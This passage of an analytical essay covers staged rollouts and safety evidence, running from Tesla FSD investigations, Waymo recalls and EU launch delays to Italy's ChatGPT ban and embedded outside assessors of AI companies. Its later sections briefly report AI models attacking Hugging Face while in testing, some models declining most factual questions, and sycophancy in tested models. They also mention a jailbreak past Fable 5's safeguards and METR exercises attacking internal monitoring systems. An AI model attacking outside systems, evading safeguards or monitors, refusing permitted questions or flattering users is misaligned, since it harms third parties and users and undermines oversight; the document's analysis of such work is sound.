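| Oct. 2024 | Investigation, upgraded March 2026 | 2,410,002, later 3,203,754 | Late or missing warnings when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras | Open in July 2026 |
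| Oct. 2025 | Investigation | 2,882,566 | Running red lights, entering wrong lanes | Awaiting data from Tesla in spring 2026 |
| Sept. 2026 | Audit | About 1,000 | How Tesla certified the Cybercab as meeting safety standards | Opened September 3 |
| Oct. 2026 | Petition | About 1,000 | Alleged speeding by robotaxis in school zones | NHTSA deciding whether to investigate |

The stop-sign recall concerned a deliberate feature. From its first release in October 2020, the beta let cars roll slowly through some all-way stops if the junction looked clear. Tesla kept the feature for more than a year while it admitted tens of thousands of drivers to the beta. A longer trial would not have helped, because the engineers already knew about it and did not consider it a fault.

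A fault that Tesla had corrected at intersections was later reported again. Tesla recalled the beta in February 2023 because it could behave incorrectly at intersections and didn't always follow speed limits, Fortune (2023) reports. One of the faults was driving straight on from a turn-only lane. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists new reports of the same behaviour, along with cars that crossed into oncoming lanes and 18 complaints about red lights. In total, NHTSA had found 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Tesla had rebuilt much of the software in the meantime, so these may not be the same defects, but the reports show that a fixed behaviour can return in a later version.

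The glare investigation began with four crashes and now covers nine, one of them fatal. On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD in Arizona killed a 71-year-old woman who had stopped to help at an earlier accident. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported that crash on June 27, 2024, and began work on a better warning system the next day. Tesla took seven months to start on a fix for a fatal fault, compared with hours for version 10.3. By Tesla's analysis, the improved system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

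NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, the step that usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency believes it may not have seen every relevant crash, because Tesla said limits in its internal data labelling had kept it from identifying them consistently. In July NHTSA was still asking Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Fourteen crashes among 2.9 million cars may be a very good record or a poor one, depending on how far those cars drove with FSD on and how many crashes nobody reported.

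The traffic-violation investigation was also moving slowly. Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them to April 13 because of the volume of data (NHTSA, 2026).

### How many miles would show that it is safe?

Human drivers in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

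Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Less serious events are more common, so testers need fewer miles to measure them. Kalra and Paddock worked out the distance for three questions:

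| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are 20% safer than humans (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

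A small beta could not supply enough miles to show that the software was safe, which is why Tesla wanted a large one. Suppose each car drove 500 miles a month with the beta switched on. The 11,704 cars of October 2021 would have taken almost four years to reach 275 million miles, while the 362,758 cars of February 2023 would have taken less than seven weeks. But Tesla could gather the evidence quickly only after releasing the software to nearly everyone who wanted it.

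Even that calculation is generous, because the formula assumes that the software stays the same. Tesla changed it every few weeks, and safe miles with one version are weaker evidence about the next. Supervised miles also measure the software and driver together, so even a billion safe miles with an attentive driver don't show how the car would do alone.

Robotaxi miles driven without a monitor measure the car alone, but a million miles is very few. At the human rate, a million miles would produce 0.77 reported injuries on average, so an ordinary human driver would have a 46 percent chance of causing none. Ten million miles would be much more informative if they were unsupervised and outsiders could see every injury report.

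### Tesla's figures and the drivers it compares itself with

In November 2025 Tesla reported that cars using FSD (Supervised) in North America went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with a US average of about 699,000. That would make them roughly seven times safer.

The two groups differ in many ways besides the software. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have better crash protection and automatic braking. Their owners tend to be older and richer than the average driver. Drivers also choose when to use FSD and may switch it off in heavy rain or at an awkward junction, so the hardest miles can be left out of the FSD figures. Tesla counted a crash against FSD if the system had been on in the five seconds before it, which covers last-moment handovers but not cases where the driver switched FSD off earlier.

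Judging by Tesla's own data, the cars and their owners seem to account for some of the gap. According to the company's safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Teslas driven without Autopilot went about 993,000 miles between crashes, about 40 percent more than the US average of 702,000.

In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's analysis "weak and misleading", citing a Reuters investigation. The criticism of the comparison is right, but it does not show that FSD is dangerous. Supervised driving could well be safer than unassisted driving in the same cars, though probably by much less than a factor of seven. A fair test would compare the same owners on the same kinds of road with the system on and off. Better still, Tesla could offer free trials to randomly chosen owners and compare all their driving with that of owners not offered one.

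### The case for testing at scale

Musk has argued that a company that believes its automation reduces deaths and injuries has a moral obligation to release it, even if people sue over the crashes that still happen. Supervision strengthens this argument because the driver can step in when the software goes wrong, and the software can react if the driver is distracted.

RAND's later work supports part of this argument. *The Enemy of Good* modelled the effects of releasing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, and of waiting until they were nearly perfect. Waiting saved no lives in the long run under any of the conditions the researchers tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early cars improve through use, and in the meantime they replace human drivers who would have killed more people.

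That conclusion depends on the cars already being somewhat safer than the average driver when they go on sale. Nobody had shown this for Tesla's beta in 2020 or 2021, and *Driving to Safety* explains why nobody could have shown it for deaths. The model also concerns cars that drive themselves, whereas Tesla's customers were supervising theirs.

A large fleet exposes problems that a small one would miss. NHTSA learned of several red-light incidents at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. A thousand test cars might never have driven through Joppa. But some of the problems the fleet exposed came to light through crashes, and NHTSA also needed help from the local police to recognise the pattern in Joppa.

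Drivers may supervise the software less carefully as it improves. A driver who has to intervene every few minutes stays alert, but may start looking at a phone after a month without intervening. NHTSA's July letter suggests that drivers in the nine glare crashes may not have known that the car could no longer see properly, or that they were responsible for stepping in. This complacency develops over months, so Tesla would have underestimated it from a group of new, carefully selected testers.

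### People who never joined the test

Drivers had asked for the beta, accepted its warnings and paid as much as $15,000 for the package, and they could switch it off. Other road users, such as cyclists, had not agreed to take part and usually couldn't tell which cars were running it. In its filing on version 10.3, Tesla described the main danger of sudden braking as a collision from behind, so part of the risk fell on people in the vehicle behind.

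It can be hard to tell whether the software or the driver imposed that risk. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). Early reports said the car was using a driver-assistance system, but federal investigators then found that the driver had overridden it (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). The crash is therefore poor evidence of a software fault, though the woman who died had no say in either the technology or how the driver used it.

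Defenders of the beta can reply that nobody gets individual consent from other road users. Learner drivers practise among strangers, and carmakers sell new models without asking pedestrians. If the technology saves lives, pedestrians benefit too.

Elected governments set the rules for learner drivers, who need a permit and must pass a test before they drive alone, but no US authority had to approve Tesla's beta before it went on public roads. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and California treated the beta as driver assistance, so Tesla did not need the state's permit for testing autonomous cars. NHTSA could act only once it had evidence of a defect. If bystanders can't consent individually, they are owed at least a review of the trial by an independent body beforehand and results that anyone can read. Tesla's beta had neither. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged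 in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in federal records still limit what the public can learn, even about deaths.

### Waymo's slower expansion

In October 2020, the month Tesla's beta began, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo had been carrying selected passengers there with a safety driver since 2017.

Tesla expanded its beta by adding drivers almost anywhere in the country, while Waymo expands mostly by adding places. In a new city, Waymo's staff first drive the cars, then supervise the software, then ride with no one at the wheel. Waymo then invites some passengers, and eventually lets anyone book a ride. In San Francisco, it invited its first riders in August 2021 and opened the service to everyone nearly three years later, in June 2024. Waymo treated motorways as a separate stage and began offering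 motorway rides to the public only in November 2025.

Waymo's crash comparison is also stronger than Tesla's. Waymo reported that over 127 million miles without a human driver, through September 2025, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. It compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where the cars went, and published the underlying data. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and the human group includes many older cars, but these two factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. By December 2026 Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles, which is plenty for judging injury rates but still below RAND's minimum for judging death rates.

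Faults still appeared as Waymo expanded. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. Waymo updated its cars by November 17 and filed a recall in December. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. The higher count after the fix doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the fleet was growing and people were looking for violations. Nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many buses the cars passed before and after the fix.

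Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles at the end of November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Some had entered closed motorway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Nine years after carrying its first passengers in Phoenix, Waymo was still finding ordinary situations that its cars handled badly. But its whole fleet was smaller than the group of Teslas that installed version 10.3 in one weekend.

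## Do launch delays caused by governments work as staged rollouts?

Waymo chooses which city gets its cars next. AI companies have released many products in the United States weeks or months before the European Union, often citing European law or a regulator's questions. These delays resemble a regional launch, but nobody designed them to find faults, so what anyone learned from them depended on what companies and regulators did in the meantime.

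### Why Europe gets AI products later

The EU dates in the table are for the first member states to get the product.

| Product | US release | EU release | Gap | Stated reason | What caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | Almost 4 months | Regulator's questions | Company choice, then a regulator's request |
| Claude website | July 11, 2023 | May 14, 2024 | 10 months | None at launch; press reports cited data protection rules | Company choice |
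| Meta AI | Sept. 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Could not train on Europeans' posts | Regulator's request about training, then company choice |
| Google's AI Overviews | May 14, 2024 | March 26, 2025 | 10 months | No specific rule named | Company choice |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Sept. 24, 2024 | Oct. 22, 2024 | 4 weeks | No specific rule named | Company choice |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Oct. 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act | Company's reading of a legal obligation |
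| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Dec. 9, 2024 | Feb. 28, 2025 | 12 weeks | No specific rule named | Company choice |
| Google's AI Mode | May 20, 2025 | Oct. 2025 | Almost 5 months | No specific rule named | Company choice |
| Apple's Live Translation on AirPods | Sept. 15, 2025 | Dec. 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act | Company's reading of a legal obligation |
| Mythos 5, after its withdrawal | June 26, 2026, for selected organisations | None by September for its successor, Mythos 5.1 | More than 2 months | US government approval | US government |

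European regulators caused only part of this delay. Bard was already available in other countries in March 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Google Bard Is Greenlit in Europe After Addressing EU Privacy Concerns*. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Google did not tell Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, until May that it planned a June launch. The commission sent detailed questions, and Google paused the launch until July. The regulator therefore caused between two and six weeks of a delay of almost four months.

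The reason for Anthropic's delay in Europe is less clear. *Claude is now available in Europe* (Anthropic, 2024) gives no reason for it, and developers in Europe had been able to build Claude into their products since earlier that year. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* repeats media reports that stricter data protection rules caused the delay. Such rules may make a company cautious even if no regulator asks it to wait. A young company may also put its largest market first.

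In June 2024 the Irish commission objected to Meta's plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta openly blamed the commission, saying that without the posts it could offer only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch Meta AI in Europe at the time (Taipei Times (2024)). The objection concerned only the training; Meta itself chose to withhold the assistant. Meta launched it in Europe in March 2025, limited to text chat according to Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request* (2025), but did not begin training on Europeans' posts until late May. Meta was evidently able to offer a product without the posts, which suggests that its refusal to launch in 2024 was at least partly meant to put pressure on the regulator.

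Apple's case is more mixed. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with theirs, and Apple said that complying could weaken users' privacy and security. It offered Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU from the start, because the act's obligations covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. This means Apple was not worried about how the AI would behave. In September 2025 it listed features it had delayed and called for the act's repeal. The engineering problem may have been real, but Apple also had a reason to let customers notice the delay.

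### When a delay teaches something

The second region can learn something from a delay if three conditions hold. It has to get the version used in the first region, or one close to it. Somebody has to watch the first region for the harms that matter. That person, or someone they report to, must have the power to change or stop the second launch.

AI Overviews come closest to meeting all three. Google made fixes for the advice about rocks and glue within weeks of the American launch in May 2024, and Europeans got the feature in March 2025. Google had also changed the underlying model by then, but its fixes to how the feature chose sources were presumably still useful. Europeans also avoided Gemini's false historical images in February 2024, because Google had not yet offered them its image generator. In both cases Google monitored the product and fixed the problems without needing any European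 authority to act.

Claude meets the first condition much less well. Americans had used its website for ten months before Europeans could, but mostly with Claude 2. Europeans received Claude 3, which had been out for only ten weeks. When a company replaces its model every few months, a longer delay adds little experience with the version that people eventually get.

Users found the well-known faults in Bing, Gemini, AI Overviews, GPT-4o and Grok in less time than even the four-week delay to ChatGPT's voice mode. Holding back a launch in one region for a year therefore adds little, except for detecting harms that take time to appear. In principle, researchers could have studied dependence on chatbots by comparing Americans and Europeans during the 18 months when Americans had Meta AI and Europeans did not. But they would have had to start measuring both populations before the European launch,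 and account for the other chatbots that Europeans could use.

A launch delay also staggers only the first version of a product. The earlier wait for the voice mode did not protect Europeans from OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. If a company changes its chatbot every few weeks, regional staging would have to apply to important updates as well as the launch.

### What the regulators obtained

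The changes that regulators won before European launches mostly concerned personal data. According to The Irish Times, Google gave Bard's users more information and better controls, and promised the Irish commission a report after three months of operation in the EU. The report was the most useful part for a staged rollout, because it gave the regulator a fixed date to review how Bard had worked in use. It would have been more useful if Google had needed the regulator's agreement to continue.

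During Meta's delay, the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, how the law applied to AI models. The board answered in December 2024. Meta later gave people longer notice and an easier form for objecting to the use of their posts. The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) adds that several companies improved their safeguards before launching in the EU. The delay gave institutions the time they need to work out such questions before Meta began the training.

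None of this would have revealed that a chatbot encourages delusions or invents medical advice. A data protection authority looks for breaches of data protection law, and its staff have neither the responsibility nor the tools to test products for safety. A delay they cause can give Europeans stronger rights over their data without fixing the product's other faults.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

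Italy went further by acting against a product that people were already using. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use and request that false statements about them be corrected or erased. It had to ask users their age at once and plan a stronger age check by September. It also had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. ChatGPT returned on April 28 (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).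 Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied many of its changes across Europe, so people in other countries benefited from Italy's ban without losing access.

Italy's month without ChatGPT resembled an experiment with the whole country as the control group, but an imperfect one, because people had ways around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that on the first working day, searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 0-to-100 index. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

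Economists have used the ban to measure what people lose without ChatGPT, and their results conflict. The same 2023 paper reported that output by Italian software developers fell by about half for two working days. It measured output by finished software releases, which only about 2.4 percent of developers with a listed employer published on an ordinary day. Broader measures of their work showed no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced that paper, covers more than 36,000 users over the first four working days. It found that less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT, and were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two days. Experienced developers fell behind only on routine jobs such as fixing bugs.

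*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Relative to the other two countries, Italian output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Italian developers averaged about six recorded contributions a week, so the drop was roughly one and a half contributions per developer over the four weeks. The study also found that novices lost the most, the reverse of the earlier result.

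Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge a job that runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a fair criticism, but it cannot fully explain why the two studies differ, because their own largest drop, 7.9 percent, came in the first week. The two teams also counted different things and chose different comparison countries. A modest loss for developers as a whole seems likely, but the evidence on novices is too contradictory to use. The claim in *Beyond Code* that ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing by 9.6 percent is also weak, because knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban. It rose above its old level afterwards, and only one week showed a clear change.

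The harm to financial analysts seems clearer. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9 percent during the ban. That is a surprisingly large effect for a four-week ban that people could get around with a VPN. Investors may have feared a longer ban, or something else may have hit those firms at the same time.

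All five papers measure the ban's downsides, but not whether it made anyone safer. A researcher could have checked whether fewer Italians typed confidential documents into a chatbot that April, or whether fewer children used one. Without that evidence, the case for the ban rests on the conditions that OpenAI accepted. Those conditions were useful, but the Garante might have obtained them by setting a deadline and leaving the service on. The Garante later tried to penalise OpenAI, but the court annulled its November 2024 order because of jurisdiction, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

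### Thirty days for the government to look

In June 2026 the US government began delaying AI products for a different reason, the fear of cyberattacks. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers of those models can then choose whether to give the government early access for up to 30 days.

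*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. It also says the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. A company that follows the order exactly would therefore give the model first to the government, then to partners, and then to the public.

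Thirty days is long enough for specialists to run thousands of tests and try to break the safeguards, so it is a sensible stage for finding dangers that a small group of experts can detect by looking for them. It would reveal little about ordinary users. Because the order's test is classified, outsiders also can't check whether a model passed.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9. On the night of June 11, Amazon called officials to share a report that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted outside it by barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model.

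Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and cited national security without giving details. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself had warned that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and three days after launch, nobody outside a small group could know how much else the same trick would unlock. When a canary release fails, engineers roll it back before they look for the cause. A government might reasonably do the same with a model that could help attack a power grid.

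The comparison weakens after the first day or two. A good rollback is quick, follows a rule the engineers chose beforehand, and ends when they understand the fault. Anthropic said on the evening of the directive that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any trick, but customers waited until July 1 to get Fable back, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risk was also present in other available models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action" (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)).

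The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. Nationality is a poor predictor of who will attack a hospital. Vetted defenders already had Mythos 5 without Fable's cyber safeguards, so a way around those safeguards was no reason to take the model from them. The government may have had other evidence, but it published none. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law.

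Some learning did follow. Anthropic compared its model with others and developed a new classifier. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, considered both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help the testers. It set up a way for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks.

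Almost all of this came from examining Amazon's report, and none of it came from having no users. While Fable was off, nobody could find its other faults. Anthropic could have tested the same method and trained the same classifier while still offering the model to a small group, or offering it without its coding features.

It is also unclear whether a 30-day review would have caught the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials did not object. Anthropic said in its statement that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Amazon's researchers found something those testers had missed or considered harmless. More time might have helped, but so might a published rule on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify delaying a model.

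Without such a rule, "voluntary" means little. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor when, two weeks after the directive, it limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the emerging system "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics quoted there worry that officials could favour one company over another, with no published criteria and no appeal. A company in that position learns to satisfy officials, which may or may not make its model safer.

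### Harms that ignore the border

The strongest objection to any regional delay is that many harms can reach people in places where the product is unavailable. While Sora was unavailable in the EU, someone in Texas could make a fake video of a European politician and post it for Europeans to watch. A criminal in any country where the chatbot works can write a convincing fraudulent email to a pensioner in Lyon. A European delay doesn't prevent harms like these, and it can leave European defenders without tools that attackers already have. The hospitals and water companies outside the United States were in that position while they waited for Mythos 5.

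The objection is much weaker for harms that fall on the user. A teenager in Milan who cannot talk to a chatbot will not become dependent on it, and the company will have no conversations with that teenager to train on. Bad medical advice and false search summaries also reach people mostly through their own use of the product. Blocking a region for a month does reduce exposure to these harms, though by less than the number of registered users suggests, because the most determined people will get around the block.

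Regulators could ask for short delays where the main danger is to users, and use the time to obtain complaints and incident figures from the region that launched first. For a product that mainly endangers other people, a delay in one region makes sense only if the places that already have it are also restricting its most dangerous uses. Longer delays need a better justification, such as a harm that develops slowly and that someone is measuring, because people go without the product's help with translation, coding and research while they wait.

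## Who learns from a staged rollout?

When a canary release fails, the evidence is in one company's logs, which usually only its own engineers read. Failures of early electric wiring were more public. If wiring set fire to a house in the 1880s, the neighbours saw the fire, a newspaper might report it, and the insurer wanted to know the cause, so Edison's rivals could learn from it almost as easily as Edison could.

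Suppose five AI companies each run a preview with 200,000 conversations, and their models share a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. Each company has an 18 percent chance of seeing the fault, and there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. But if only one company sees it and tells nobody, the other four may well release models with the fault to everyone. Sharing findings helps only with faults that several models have in common, but many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models.

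### Do companies learn from each other's failures?

Railroads learned from other railroads' accidents, at least some of the time. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) studied accident costs at the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate it considers acceptable. When the two differed, the railroad benefited less from its own experience and more from the operations and accidents of other railroads. Dahlin and Baum explain that companies refine what they already do when they perform as expected, but look beyond their own practices when the results surprise them.

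If AI companies behave as the railroads did, a developer that has just had a disastrous launch has the most use for its competitors' records, but it can't read them. The railroads could read each other's accident records because they had to report accidents to a federal agency that publishes the data.

*My Accident or Yours*, a later chapter by Dahlin and Baum, distinguishes four ways to learn from a failure. A railroad can analyse its own accident, copy what another railroad did after one, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow new rules that regulators base on patterns across the industry. A company that keeps its logs private can still learn in the first way, but the other three require somebody outside the company to know about the accident.

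*Failing to learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined the organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. These organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the knowledge they gained from failures faded more slowly. This is probably partly because people investigate failed launches more thoroughly than successful ones. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, for example, a commission went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

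Both studies infer learning from later results, and the size of the effects would not carry over from trains and rockets to chatbots. Failures are also hard to hide in the industries they studied. An AI company can hide a failed preview quite easily, so competitors hear mostly about its successes, which teach less than failures do.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

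The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting system the next year. Pilots distrusted it, since the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports because it had no such powers.

NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they add a report to a public database. They also send the pilot a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule by accident, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or a pilot with another violation in the past five years. It gives pilots an incentive to report near misses. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the database to calculate how often a mistake happens, but it is useful for finding out which mistakes are possible.

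The National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't regulate airlines, investigates crashes and publishes its findings and recommendations. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still come up in court.

AI has no equivalent. OpenAI itself wrote the official report on the Hugging Face breach. On July 28, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed outside investigations of such incidents and described what access investigators would need and how they should share their findings.

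### What AI companies share now

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at launch, and sometimes a post-mortem when something goes wrong. Anthropic's post-mortems on Claude and OpenAI's on GPT-4o were unusually frank, and any competitor could learn from them. But the company chooses whether to write a post-mortem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption of system cards and similar documents is uneven, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

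Companies also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is a sensible channel for reporting a jailbreak that nobody has fixed yet, but outsiders can't tell how much information members share through it. The agreement also mainly covers severe risks, so a member that finds its chatbot flatters people has no particular duty to tell the others.

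In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except OpenAI's o3. A company's tests reflect what its staff already worry about, so a competitor can find problems they missed. But all of these models were already on sale, and the same exchange would have been more valuable during a preview. Neither company showed the other its records of real use.

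### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools and offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions.

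EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but can make METR remove information in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

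A company's formal right to veto an outside assessment is a poor guide to how much the public will learn from it. Older terms let Anthropic veto the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. It had no veto over METR's next major study, yet it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had far more to protect in the later study, which drew on extensive internal data, whereas the October review relied only on a report Anthropic had written. An assessor can therefore learn a great deal from deeper access without the public learning much more.

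OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

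*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can't publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the finished model could not have caught that incident. Transluce will give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI, but the next company in Hugging Face's position won't see them.

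Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without involving the airline. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair answer for a first attempt, but OpenAI should remove the limit on talking to staff first, because employees know about problems that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about.

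An assessor that works at several companies can also use what it learns at one when it assesses another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also lists two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked internal monitoring systems, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times. Confidentiality may prevent METR from telling one company what it saw at the other, but its staff will know where to look for similar weaknesses.

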